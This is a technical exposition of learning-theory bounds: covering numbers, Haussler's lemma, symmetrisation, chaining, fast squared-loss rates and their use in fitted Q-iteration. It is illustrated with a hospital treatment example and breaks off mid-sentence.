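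A class of 0/1 functions can have such a distribution-free bound only if its VC dimension is finite. If the class shatters $m$ points, it produces all $2^m$ lists of values on them. *A packing lemma for VCN${}_k$-dimension and learning high-dimensional data* (2025) uses the standard estimate that at most $2^{h(c)m}$ lists differ from a given list in at most $cm$ places, where $h$ is the binary entropy. For $c=0.1$ the entropy is about 0.469, so under the uniform distribution on the $m$ points, a cover at tolerance 0.1 needs at least $2^{0.53m}$ functions. If the hospital allowed every possible treatment rule, a cover for its 10,000 distinct patients would need more than $2^{5{,}300}$ functions. The paper proves an analogous converse for a generalisation of the VC dimension to data about groups of objects.

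### Covers in the sup norm

A sup-norm cover is stricter because some centre must be within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point, or at every point of the sample. A centre can be within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ in $L_1$ distance despite a large error on a few patients.

The rules "treat above 2.0" and "treat above 2.1" disagree only about patients whose lactate lies between the two values. If there are few such patients, the rules are close in $L_1$, but even one puts them at distance 1 in the sup norm. On $n$ patients with different lactate levels, the cutoff rules produce $n+1$ different lists of decisions, all at sup-norm distance 1 from each other, so the sup-norm covering number is $n+1$ at any tolerance below one half. On the whole real line it is infinite, even though the pseudo-dimension is 1.

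For a sample of size $n$ there is still a useful bound. Round every value down to a multiple of $2\varepsilon$, which turns each function into a list of whole numbers from 0 to $\lfloor B/(2\varepsilon)\rfloor$ and doesn't raise the pseudo-dimension. An extension of Sauer's lemma to whole numbers then gives, for $n \ge d$,

$$N_\infty(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}) \le \sum_{i=0}^d\binom{n}{i}\Big\lfloor\frac{B}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rfloor^i \le \Big(\frac{en}{d}\Big\lfloor\frac{B}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rfloor\Big)^d$$

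whenever $2\varepsilon \le B$. For the hospital's linear class at tolerance 0.5 the logarithm is 83.5 with 10,000 records and 120 with a million. The $L_1$ figure stays at 40.7 in both cases.

Mendelson and Vershynin (2002), in *Entropy, Combinatorial Dimensions and Random Averages*, found the same contrast using the fat-shattering dimension, which is like the pseudo-dimension but counts a pattern only if the functions clear their thresholds by a set margin. Let $v$ be this dimension at a margin proportional to the tolerance $t$. For functions bounded by 1, they bound the logarithm of the $L_p$ covering number by $Cp^2v\log^2(2/t)$, which does not depend on the sample size $n$, and the logarithm of the sup-norm covering number by $Cv\log^2(n/(tv))$, which does. The squared logarithm makes the $L_p$ bound weaker than Haussler's when the pseudo-dimension is small, but the fat-shattering dimension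 can be finite when the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

### Recent sharpenings and formal proofs

Most later improvements to Haussler's theorem use extra structure. For example, a packing can contain fewer sets if every set in the family is small. *A Note on the Size-Sensitive Packing Lemma* (2015) proves such a bound with a simple change to Chazelle's version of the proof, and *Two Proofs for Shallow Packings* refines it for geometric families. A value function's subgraph is small only when the function's average value is a small fraction of $B$, as might happen when rewards are rare.

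For the fat-shattering dimension, earlier proofs first bounded a packing and then converted it into a covering bound, which changes the margin at which the dimension has to be finite. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) bounds covering numbers directly and so finds the best possible margin. Haussler's $L_1$ bound loses less from the conversion because the pseudo-dimension doesn't depend on a margin.

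*A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (Shao and Tao, October 2026) proves a counterpart for predictions made in sequence. Haussler's cover may depend on the whole list of patients. The sequential cover is a single finite family of predictors, fixed in advance, that receive patients one at a time and must still approximate every function on every possible sequence. In the normalised $L_p$ distance, the paper bounds the size of this family by $(C/\varepsilon^p)^{D}$, where $C$ is a universal constant and $D$ is a sequential version of the fat-shattering dimension. It also proves a matching lower bound, so the exponent $2D$ of $1/\varepsilon$ in $L_2$ is necessary in the sequential setting too.

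The sequential requirement is much harder to meet. The cutoff rules have VC dimension 1, but their sequential dimension is infinite, and the number of predictors needed to cover them grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. An offline learner has all its records from the start, so a cover that depends on the whole list is enough.

Researchers have formalised parts of this argument in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes Sauer's lemma in the proof assistant Lean. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalises covering numbers and Dudley's entropy integral, which combines covers at many tolerances, and records several conditions that textbooks usually leave out. It also proves that $(2p+1)^{\lceil R^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil}$ functions are enough to cover, at tolerance $\varepsilon$ in $L_2$, the linear functions of $p$ suitably scaled features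 whose weights have absolute values summing to at most $R$. For 1,000 features, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the logarithm of this bound is about 760, while that of Haussler's $L_2$ bound for functions between $-1$ and 1 is about 7,700, because the pseudo-dimension does not depend on the size of the weights. *Geometric discrepancy*, an online guide with Lean statements, includes the packing lemma as an axiom, without proof.

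## How does a covering number give uniform convergence?

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of functions with values between 0 and $B$, and let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be independent records. Write $Pf$ for the expectation of $f(z)$ and $P_nf$ for the average of $f$ over the records. David Pollard proved in 1984 that

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|P_nf-Pf|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 8\,\mathbb{E}\big[N_1(\varepsilon/8,\mathcal{F})\big]\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{128B^2}\Big).$$

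The covering number uses the $L_1$ distance on the recorded points, so it varies from sample to sample, and the bound contains its expectation. Haussler's bound holds for every sample, so it can replace the expectation. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) combines the two results to analyse an algorithm that repeatedly fits a value function to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

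### Why a cover under $\mu$ is not enough

There seems to be an easier proof. Take a finite cover under the data distribution $\mu$, apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to its centres, and then move from each function $f$ to its nearest centre $g$:

$$|P_nf-Pf|\le|P_nf-P_ng|+|P_ng-Pg|+|Pg-Pf|.$$

The union bound controls the middle term, and the last term is small because $f$ and $g$ are close under $\mu$. But nothing in this argument controls the first term, which depends on how $f$ and $g$ differ on the recorded points and is often overlooked.

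Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function that equals 1 on some finite set of states and 0 elsewhere. If the readings are continuous, a finite set has probability zero, so every function in the class is at distance zero from the constant 0. That constant alone covers the class at any tolerance, and the easier proof would give the same error as for a single function. But for any sample, the class contains a function that equals 1 on every recorded state. That function has sample average 1 but expectation 0.

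That class has infinite pseudo-dimension. A finite pseudo-dimension reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, the rules that treat patients whose lactate lies in an interval have VC dimension 2. Some of these intervals contain a new patient's reading with probability 1/10,000, so under $\mu$ their rules are almost identical to never treating. Any such interval fixed in advance contains on average one of the 10,000 recorded patients, but the fullest such interval usually contains seven or eight.

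Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, bound this effect. Consider all pairs of policies that disagree about a new patient with probability at most $p$. On $n$ recorded patients, the largest number of disagreements for any such pair is on average at most a constant times

$$np+\sqrt{p\,n\,v\log n}+v\log n,$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the sets on which two policies disagree. The term $v\log n$ remains however small $p$ is.

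The easier proof assumes that functions close under $\mu$ are also close on the sample. Showing this requires uniform convergence for the functions $|f-g|$, which is a version of what the proof is meant to establish. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) proves this step as a separate theorem for a class of smooth functions.

### A second sample that nobody collects

Pollard's proof gets rid of the expectation first. Imagine a second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution, with averages $P_n'f$. Suppose the real sample contains a failure, a function $\tilde f$ with $|P_n\tilde f-P\tilde f|>\varepsilon$. The choice of $\tilde f$ depends on the real sample but not on the imaginary one, so Chebyshev's inequality applies to $P_n'\tilde f$. The variance of $\tilde f(z)$ is at most $B^2/4$, so $P_n'\tilde f$ is more than $\varepsilon/2$ from $P\tilde f$ with probability at most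 $B^2/(n\varepsilon^2)$. This is at most one half when $n\ge2B^2/\varepsilon^2$. (For smaller $n$ Pollard's bound exceeds 1 and there is nothing to prove.) So whenever there is a failure, the two averages of $\tilde f$ differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ at least half the time:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_f|P_nf-Pf|>\varepsilon\Big)\le2\Pr\Big(\sup_f|P_nf-P_n'f|>\varepsilon/2\Big).$$

The right side depends on each function only through its values on $2n$ points, as MLweb's *My first VC bound* points out for classifiers. The memorising functions differ from 0 on those points, so they can now be distinguished from the zero function.

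The next step is to attach random signs. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have the same distribution, swapping them changes no probabilities, but it flips the sign of $f(z_i)-f(z_i')$. We can therefore multiply each difference by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. If the average of $\sigma_i(f(z_i)-f(z_i'))$ exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ in absolute value, then the signed average over one of the two samples exceeds $\varepsilon/4$. This costs another factor of 2:

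$$\Pr\Big(\sup_f|P_nf-Pf|>\varepsilon\Big)\le4\Pr\Big(\sup_f\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(z_i)\Big|>\varepsilon/4\Big).$$

These two steps together are called symmetrisation.

### Covering the observed points

Now hold the records fixed, so that only the signs are random. Take a smallest cover of $\mathcal{F}$ at tolerance $\varepsilon/8$ in the empirical $L_1$ distance. If $g$ is the centre nearest to $f$, then whatever the signs turn out to be,

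$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(z_i)-\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ig(z_i)\Big|\le\frac1n\sum_i|f(z_i)-g(z_i)|\le\frac\varepsilon8.$$

So if the signed average of some $f$ exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, that of its centre exceeds $\varepsilon/8$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the signed average of a fixed centre with values between 0 and $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/8$ with probability at most $2\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/(128B^2))$. (Centres with values outside this range can be clipped to it without moving further from the functions they cover.) A union bound over the centres multiplies this bound by $N_1(\varepsilon/8,\mathcal{F})$. Multiplying by the factor 4 from symmetrisation and averaging over the records gives Pollard's inequality.

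The cover may depend on the records because the signs are independent of them. Haussler's bound doesn't require independent points. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) uses a bound of the same kind on the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs formed from $n$ records, even though these pairs overlap heavily.

Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, apply a union bound to a cover chosen for the observed feature vectors, without using random signs. Their learner works online, so later features depend on earlier rewards, and a cover chosen after the features are observed may depend on the noise in those rewards. A cover fixed in advance avoids this dependence. For functions that are linear in $d$ features and bounded by 1 everywhere, the volume argument gives such a cover,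 with $(1+2/\alpha)^d$ functions that approximate every member of the class within $\alpha$ at every state and action.

Another repair is to keep the population distance but require that, for every $f$, the cover contains a $g$ that is at least as large as $f$ everywhere, with $P(g-f)\le\gamma$. Then $P_nf\le P_ng$ on any sample, and $P_ng$ is close to $Pg$, which is at most $Pf+\gamma$. A second family that lies below the functions gives the bound in the other direction. Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, use a cover from above to estimate the distribution of states in a dataset. The class of memorising functions has no finite cover of this kind with small $\gamma$, so this argument does not apply to it.

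*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) prefers empirical covers because their covering numbers can in principle be computed from the dataset, whereas computing population covering numbers requires knowing the data distribution.

### How many records the bound needs

Insert Haussler's bound at tolerance $\varepsilon/8$ and set the failure probability to $\delta$. It is enough to have

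$$n\ge\frac{128B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[\log\frac8\delta+\log\big(e(d+1)\big)+d\log\frac{16eB}{\varepsilon}\Big].$$

For $d=10$, $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $12{,}800\times(5.08+3.40+60.75)$, about 886,000 records. Solving for the error instead gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

$$|P_nf-Pf|\le8B\sqrt{\frac{2\big[d\log(16e\sqrt n)+\log(8e(d+1)/\delta)\big]}{n}}.$$

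The error is therefore of order $B\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. The $\log n$ appears because a smaller error requires a finer cover. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) gives the same reason for the $\log n$ in a related bound.

Hoeffding's inequality requires only 184 records for one function fixed in advance, so the requirement has grown by a factor of about 4,800. The size of the class accounts for a factor of 19, since the logarithm rises from 3.7 to 69.2. The other factor of 256 comes from the proof and would be the same for any class. Working at $\varepsilon/8$ instead of $\varepsilon$ contributes 64, because the requirement scales with the inverse square of the tolerance, and the random signs contribute 4 by doubling the range of each term. Each unit of $d$ adds about 78,000 records, but would add about 300 with Hoeffding's constants.

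An easy way to remove some of this waste is to subtract $B/2$ from every function. This halves the largest absolute value without changing the deviations or the covering numbers, so the 128 becomes 32 and the requirement falls to about 222,000. *Probably Approximately Consensus* uses a version that covers the class on both samples together, which avoids splitting the signed difference into two parts.

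0/1 functions need no tolerance, because Sauer's lemma bounds the number of exact patterns on the $2n$ points. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Symmetrization. Pessimistic VC inequality* gives the bound $4(2en/d)^d\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/8)$, which requires about 90,000 records in the same example. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) extends this approach to real-valued functions without covers. A function's average is determined by the fraction of records on which it exceeds each threshold, and for a fixed threshold, the indicators of whether each function exceeds it have VC dimension at most $d$. The proof then takes a union bound over a grid of thresholds and adds an allowance for rounding. With MIT's constants, this argument requires about 420,000 records.

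Even the smallest of these sample sizes can be far larger than a particular class needs. For the lactate cutoff rules, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same guarantee for all cutoffs at once as Hoeffding's gives for one, so 184 records are enough. Pollard's and Haussler's bounds with $d=1$ require 164,000. So 886,000 is a poor estimate of how much data a hospital needs, and the formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

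### Covers at many scales

A fine cover contains many functions that are nearly the same, but the union bound counts a separate deviation for each, on the scale of the full range $B$. Chaining, the argument behind Dudley's entropy integral, approximates $f$ crudely and then adds a series of smaller and smaller corrections. There are more possible corrections at finer scales, but each can contribute less.

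The starting point is a form of symmetrisation for averages, stated in a set of lecture notes, *Lecture 25*: the expected worst deviation is at most twice the expected value of $\sup_f|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(z_i)|$. Shift the functions so that their values lie within $B/2$ of zero. For $k=1,2,\dots$ take a cover of size $N_k$ at tolerance $\varepsilon_k=B/2^{k+1}$ in the empirical $L_2$ distance, and let $f_k$ be its member nearest to $f$. Let $f_0=0$ and $N_0=1$. On the recorded points,

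$$f=(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+(f_3-f_2)+\cdots$$

The correction $f_k-f_{k-1}$ has $L_2$ length at most $\varepsilon_k+\varepsilon_{k-1}=3\varepsilon_k$, and there are at most $N_kN_{k-1}$ different corrections at scale $k$. Massart's lemma bounds the expected largest signed average among $M$ fixed vectors of length at most $\rho$ by $\rho\sqrt{2\log(2M)/n}$. Adding over the scales gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_f\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(z_i)\Big|\le\sum_{k\ge1}3\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N_kN_{k-1})}{n}}.$$

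Haussler's $L_2$ bound makes $\log N_k$ grow linearly in $k$, at a rate proportional to $d$, while $\varepsilon_k$ halves at every step. The sum therefore converges to a constant times $B\sqrt{d/n}$, with no $\log n$ factor. The covers are in $L_2$ because the typical size of a signed average is the vector's $L_2$ length divided by $\sqrt n$.

This bounds the expected worst deviation. Changing one record moves the worst deviation by at most $B/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent variables, adding only $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d=10$ and $B=1$, the sum over scales is about $19.8/\sqrt n$ and the whole bound is about $40.8/\sqrt n$.

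| Argument, for $d=10$, $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one function fixed in advance | 184 |
| Chaining | 166,000 |
| Pollard and Haussler, after subtracting $B/2$ | 222,000 |
| Grid of thresholds | 420,000 |
| Pollard and Haussler | 886,000 |

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, chaining requires 17 million records, while the shifted version of Pollard's inequality requires 30 million. The gain is modest here because the logarithm that chaining removes is only about 6.

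Whitehouse and colleagues apply the same argument to an adaptive experiment, in which an algorithm assigns treatments and learns as it goes. They give the $t$-th participant a weight of $t^{-\beta}$. When $\beta<1/2$, their bound on the part of the error due to the random draw of participants is $\sqrt{v/n}$ up to constants, where $v$ plays the role of the pseudo-dimension. At $\beta=1/2$ a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ returns, but it comes from the unequal weights, not from the covers.

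### Faster rates for squared loss

Fitted value iteration chooses each function by regression. Each record has an input $x$ and a target $y$, such as the reward plus the discounted value that a fixed function assigns to the next state. The best prediction of $y$ is $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, and we measure the error of a function $f$ by its mean squared difference from $f^*$, $P(f-f^*)^2$.

Pollard's inequality requires more samples than necessary here. To get a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, we must estimate averages of squares to within about $\varepsilon^2$, so the sample size $n$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$. In Munos and Szepesvári's bound, the number of sampled states is $128(8V/\varepsilon)^4$ times a logarithm. For values up to $V=10$ and an error of $\varepsilon=1$, the factor multiplying the logarithm is about 5.2 billion.

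Squared loss has a property that Pollard's inequality doesn't use. Suppose $f$, $f^*$ and $y$ all lie between 0 and $B$, and let

$$Y_f=(f(x)-y)^2-(f^*(x)-y)^2=(f(x)-f^*(x))\,(f(x)+f^*(x)-2y).$$

The expectation of $Y_f$ is exactly $P(f-f^*)^2$, because $y$ averages to $f^*(x)$ at each $x$. The second factor is at most $2B$ in absolute value, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_f)\le\mathbb{E}[Y_f^2]\le4B^2\,\mathbb{E}[Y_f].$$

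When $f$ is close to $f^*$, the variance of $Y_f$ is therefore small too. Bernstein's inequality, unlike Hoeffding's, takes the variance into account. For a finite class, let $L=\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_f]\le P_nY_f+\sqrt{\frac{8B^2\,\mathbb{E}[Y_f]\,L}{n}}+\frac{2B^2L}{3n}.$$

The square root is at most $\frac12\mathbb{E}[Y_f]+4B^2L/n$, since the geometric mean of two numbers is at most their average. Now let $\hat f$ be the function that minimises the squared loss on the records. Realizability, here the assumption that $f^*$ is in the class, implies that $\hat f$ fits the records at least as well as $f^*$, so $P_nY_{\hat f}\le0$. Rearranging gives

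$$P(\hat f-f^*)^2\le\frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{B^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million functions, $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 records, this bound is about 0.016, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.058. With a million records, the values are 0.00016 and 0.0058. For $B=10$ and a root-mean-square error of 1, the factor in front of the logarithm is 933, compared with 5.2 billion in Munos and Szepesvári's bound, which also covers cases where $f^*$ is not in the class.

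If realizability fails slightly, the bound keeps its fast-rate term but gains an approximation error that does not shrink with more data. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) compares $\hat f$ with the best approximation to $f^*$ in the class and applies Bernstein's inequality to that approximation too. With the constants above, the error is at most three times the best mean squared error achievable in the class, plus a term of order $B^2L/n$.

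For an infinite class we need a cover of the functions $Y_f$. Since $|Y_f-Y_g|\le2B|f-g|$, a cover of $\mathcal{F}$ at tolerance $\gamma/(2B)$ gives a cover of the $Y_f$ at tolerance $\gamma$. Huang and colleagues combine such a cover with a uniform version of Bernstein's inequality, whose proof requires a tolerance proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. The cube only triples the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in Haussler's bound, so the error is of order $d\log n/n$. Wu and colleagues get a total squared error over the observed points of order $d\log n$, which is the same rate once divided by $n$.

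The constants are again very large. For a single policy and a single set of $d$ features, Huang and colleagues' error term is $221{,}184\,d\log(n/\delta)/n$ times the squared range of the functions. With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term stays above the squared range until $n$ reaches about 46 million records, and the bound is vacuous before then. The rate in $n$ is informative, but the bound is too loose to use for planning a study.

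Bernstein's inequality can also help without squared loss, if the relevant functions have small variance. *Learning to Price with Persuasion* (2026) uses a theorem of Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil that replaces the true variance with the sample variance, so the bound can be computed from the data. The theorem uses sup-norm covers on the sample, and the paper restates it in terms of the pseudo-dimension.

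Chaining removes the logarithm from the slow rate for every class of finite pseudo-dimension, but the logarithm in the fast rate cannot always be removed. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely states, the true function is zero, and the class contains the indicator of every set of at most ten states, so $d=10$. A sample of 10,000 records misses about 13 states on average. The indicator of ten missed states fits every record perfectly, so least squares may return it. Its mean squared error is $10/2{,}000=0.005$, which is five times $d/n$.

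## How are the bounds applied to classes of Q-functions?

Fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline algorithm, finds a policy through a series of regressions, so the squared-loss bounds apply to each one. Let $\mathcal{T}$ without a superscript be the Bellman operator that assumes the best action tomorrow:

$$(\mathcal{T}g)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}g(s',a')\big].$$

The Q-function of the best policy, $Q^*$, is the only function that satisfies $Q^*=\mathcal{T}Q^*$ everywhere.

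The algorithm starts from $f_0=0$. In round $k$ it gives each record the target $y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s_i',a')$ and sets $f_k$ to the $f$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ that minimises $\sum_i(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i)^2$. After the last round, the hospital follows the greedy policy, which chooses the action with the larger value of $f_k$.

Suppose a patient gets the drug and is stable the next day, and the current function gives the new readings a value of 6.2 with the drug and 5.1 without it. The target is then $1+0.9\times6.2=6.58$. In the first round the targets are just the rewards, so $f_1$ predicts whether a patient will be stable tomorrow. If every regression were perfect, $f_k$ would be the largest expected discounted reward over $k$ days, which is within $\gamma^kV$ of $Q^*$.

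The best prediction of the targets in round $k$ is $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$. The fast rate for squared loss requires this function to be in $\mathcal{Q}$. Because $f_{k-1}$ could be any member of $\mathcal{Q}$, analyses of fitted Q-iteration assume Bellman completeness.

### The same records in every round

The squared-loss bound assumes that the formula for the targets does not depend on the data. This holds in the first round, but from the second round on, the formula contains $f_{k-1}$, which the algorithm fitted to the same data.

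Using fresh records in every round would avoid this problem. But with $\gamma=0.9$ the algorithm needs about 100 rounds before the effect of starting from zero becomes negligible, so each round would use only 100 of the hospital's 10,000 records.

The alternative to splitting the records is uniform convergence over all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ in $\mathcal{Q}$, where $g$ is the function inside the target. For a finite class, the union bound runs over $|\mathcal{Q}|^2$ pairs, which doubles the $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$ term. Reusing the records therefore increases the number needed by a factor of about 2, compared with 100 for splitting them.

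Munos and Szepesvári compared reusing the same samples in every round of fitted value iteration with drawing fresh samples each round. For a fixed total number of samples, their error bound is smaller with reuse once the number of rounds exceeds the pseudo-dimension of the class of differences $f-\mathcal{T}g$. In their simulation, reusing the samples barely changed the average error and made the results vary much less between runs.

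### A cover for the losses

For an infinite class, the functions that need a cover are the losses

$$\ell_{f,g}(z)=\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}g(s',a')\big)^2,\qquad f,g\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

Both $f$ and the target lie between 0 and $V$. Since $u^2-v^2=(u-v)(u+v)$, replacing $f$ by $\bar f$ and $g$ by $\bar g$ changes the loss by at most

$$2V\Big(|f(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)|+\gamma\big|\max_{a'}g(s',a')-\max_{a'}\bar g(s',a')\big|\Big).$$

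Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of maxima, the functions $\max_{a'}g(\cdot,a')$ of the state alone. If we cover $\mathcal{Q}$ on the recorded state-action pairs and $\mathcal{M}$ on the recorded next states, every combination of two centres gives a centre for the losses. Therefore

$$N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{L})\le N_1\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{4V},\mathcal{Q}\Big)\,N_1\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{4\gamma V},\mathcal{M}\Big),$$

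where $\mathcal{L}$ is the class of all the losses $\ell_{f,g}$.

It remains to cover the maxima. Two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions, which is at most the sum of the differences over all actions:

$$\big|\max_{a}g(s',a)-\max_{a}\bar g(s',a)\big|\le\sum_{a}|g(s',a)-\bar g(s',a)|.$$

Suppose each of the $K$ actions has its own function from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of pseudo-dimension $d$, as in the hospital's linear class, which has four weights for each of its two actions. We can cover each action's function at tolerance $\varepsilon/K$ and combine the covers, which takes $N_1(\varepsilon/K,\mathcal{F})^K$ centres. The logarithm of this number is about $Kd\log(2eKV/\varepsilon)$, so the bound for the maximum over $K$ actions has a factor of $Kd$ in front of the logarithm, where the bound for a single action has $d$.

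This is wasteful if the actions share parameters. For example, 100 drug doses might share eight weights, with the dose as one of the features. Covering each dose separately gives an exponent of 800, because the count includes combinations of functions that never occur together. It is better to pair every recorded next state with every action and cover $\mathcal{Q}$ once on all $Kn$ pairs. An average over these pairs is the sum above divided by $K$, so

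$$N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{M})\le N_1\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{K},\mathcal{Q}\Big)\le e(D_Q+1)\Big(\frac{2eKV}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{D_Q}.$$

Here $D_Q$ is the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal{Q}$ as a class of functions of state and action, and $K$ appears only inside the logarithm. When each action has its own function, $D_Q$ is at most $Kd$, so this bound also covers the previous case.

For the hospital, $D_Q=8$, $K=2$ and $V=10$. With losses that range up to 100 and a tolerance of 1, the logarithm of the covering number is at most 134. If $g$ were fixed, this bound would be about 65.

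### Why not minimise the Bellman error directly?

Fitted Q-iteration may never settle on one function. It seems simpler to look for a single $f$ that is close to its own target, by minimising the average of $\ell_{f,f}$. But for a given state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{f,f}\big]=(f-\mathcal{T}f)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big).$$

The variance depends on $f$, so minimising the average loss favours functions that assign similar values to all possible next states, even if those values are wrong.

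Suppose critical patients are unstable today, and by tomorrow half will have recovered and half deteriorated. Recovered patients stay stable and deteriorated patients stay unstable. With only one possible treatment, the true values are 10 for recovered patients, 0 for deteriorated patients and $0.9\times5=4.5$ for critical patients. If each group makes up a third of the records, the true function has an average loss of 6.75, because its prediction for critical patients is always off by 4.5. The constant function 3.33 has an average loss of only 0.22, and it would still have the lower loss with more records.

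In fitted Q-iteration, the function inside the target stays fixed during each regression, so the target's variance is the same for every candidate $f$ and doesn't affect which one the regression selects.

If a simulator is available, double sampling also solves this problem. The learner draws two independent next states for the same state and action, computes the difference between $f$ and its target for each, and multiplies the two differences. The expected product is $(f-\mathcal{T}f)^2$. In the example, the true function's two differences for critical patients are independently $+4.5$ or $-4.5$, so their product averages zero.

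In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization*, Maillard, Munos and colleagues (2010) analysed this estimator for a fixed policy and functions linear in $d$ features. For large enough $n$, the true squared Bellman error of the function it selects exceeds the estimate by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Because the estimate can be negative, the usual argument for a faster rate does not apply.

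The second sample is not always available, since a hospital, for example, cannot treat the same patient twice on the same day. Without it, no algorithm can avoid the difficulty in every case. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any algorithm there is a process with $S$ states and one action, and a class of only two functions, for which the squared Bellman error of the algorithm's choice exceeds that of the better function by at least a constant times $\min(1,\sqrt S/n)$ on average. A class of two functions has pseudo-dimension at most 1, so no bound in terms of the pseudo-dimension alone can hold without the second sample.

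### An auxiliary class

The variance can also be estimated and subtracted. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, did this with a second function $h$ that tries to predict the same targets. The variance enters both losses equally, so it cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{f,f}-\ell_{h,f}\big]=\|f-\mathcal{T}f\|^2-\|h-\mathcal{T}f\|^2,$$

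where $\|\cdot\|$ is the $L_2$ distance under the data distribution. The algorithm chooses the $h$ in an auxiliary class $\mathcal{G}$ that makes the difference largest, and then the $f$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ that makes this largest difference smallest. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains $\mathcal{T}f$, the best $h$ is $\mathcal{T}f$ and the difference equals the squared Bellman error. In the example, the true function now gets 0 and the constant still gets 0.22.

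If $\mathcal{G}$ doesn't contain $\mathcal{T}f$, the algorithm subtracts too much. For example, if both classes in the example contain only constants, the difference for the constant function 3.33 is exactly zero, although its root-mean-square Bellman error is 0.47. When $\mathcal{G}=\mathcal{Q}$, the condition that $\mathcal{G}$ contains every $\mathcal{T}f$ is called Bellman completeness. A separate $\mathcal{G}$ is more flexible because enlarging it doesn't add new functions $f$ whose images it must also contain.

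Chen and Jiang related this method to fitted Q-iteration when $\mathcal{G}=\mathcal{Q}$. If the smallest value of the maximised difference on the records is zero, the $f$ that attains it is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration, so another round would return the same function. If that value is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and oscillates.

The proof of uniform convergence now has to cover $f$, $h$ and the maxima of $f$. With Haussler's bound, the exponent is $2D_Q$ plus the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal{G}$.

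### From regression error to policy loss

Suppose every regression has a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$ under the data distribution $\mu$, so $\|f_k-\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}\|\le\varepsilon$ for every $k$. The hospital cares about how much reward the greedy policy loses compared with the best policy. Chen and Jiang's proof relates this loss to $\varepsilon$ in three steps.

The data may contain few of the states that a policy visits. Let $C$ be the largest concentrability coefficient of any policy on any day. The mean squared error under any reachable distribution is then at most $C$ times the mean squared error under the data distribution $\mu$. So if the root-mean-square error under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$, it is at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ under any reachable distribution.

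Next, let $e_k$ be the largest root-mean-square difference between $f_k$ and $Q^*$ over all reachable distributions. We can split $f_k-Q^*$ into $f_k-\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$, which is the new regression error, and $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}-\mathcal{T}Q^*$, which is the previous error carried forward one day and discounted. So

$$e_k\le\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\gamma e_{k-1},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad e_k\le\frac{\sqrt C\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^kV.$$

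Finally, suppose the greedy policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ where the best action is $a^*$. It does so because $f_k(s,a)\ge f_k(s,a^*)$, which means that

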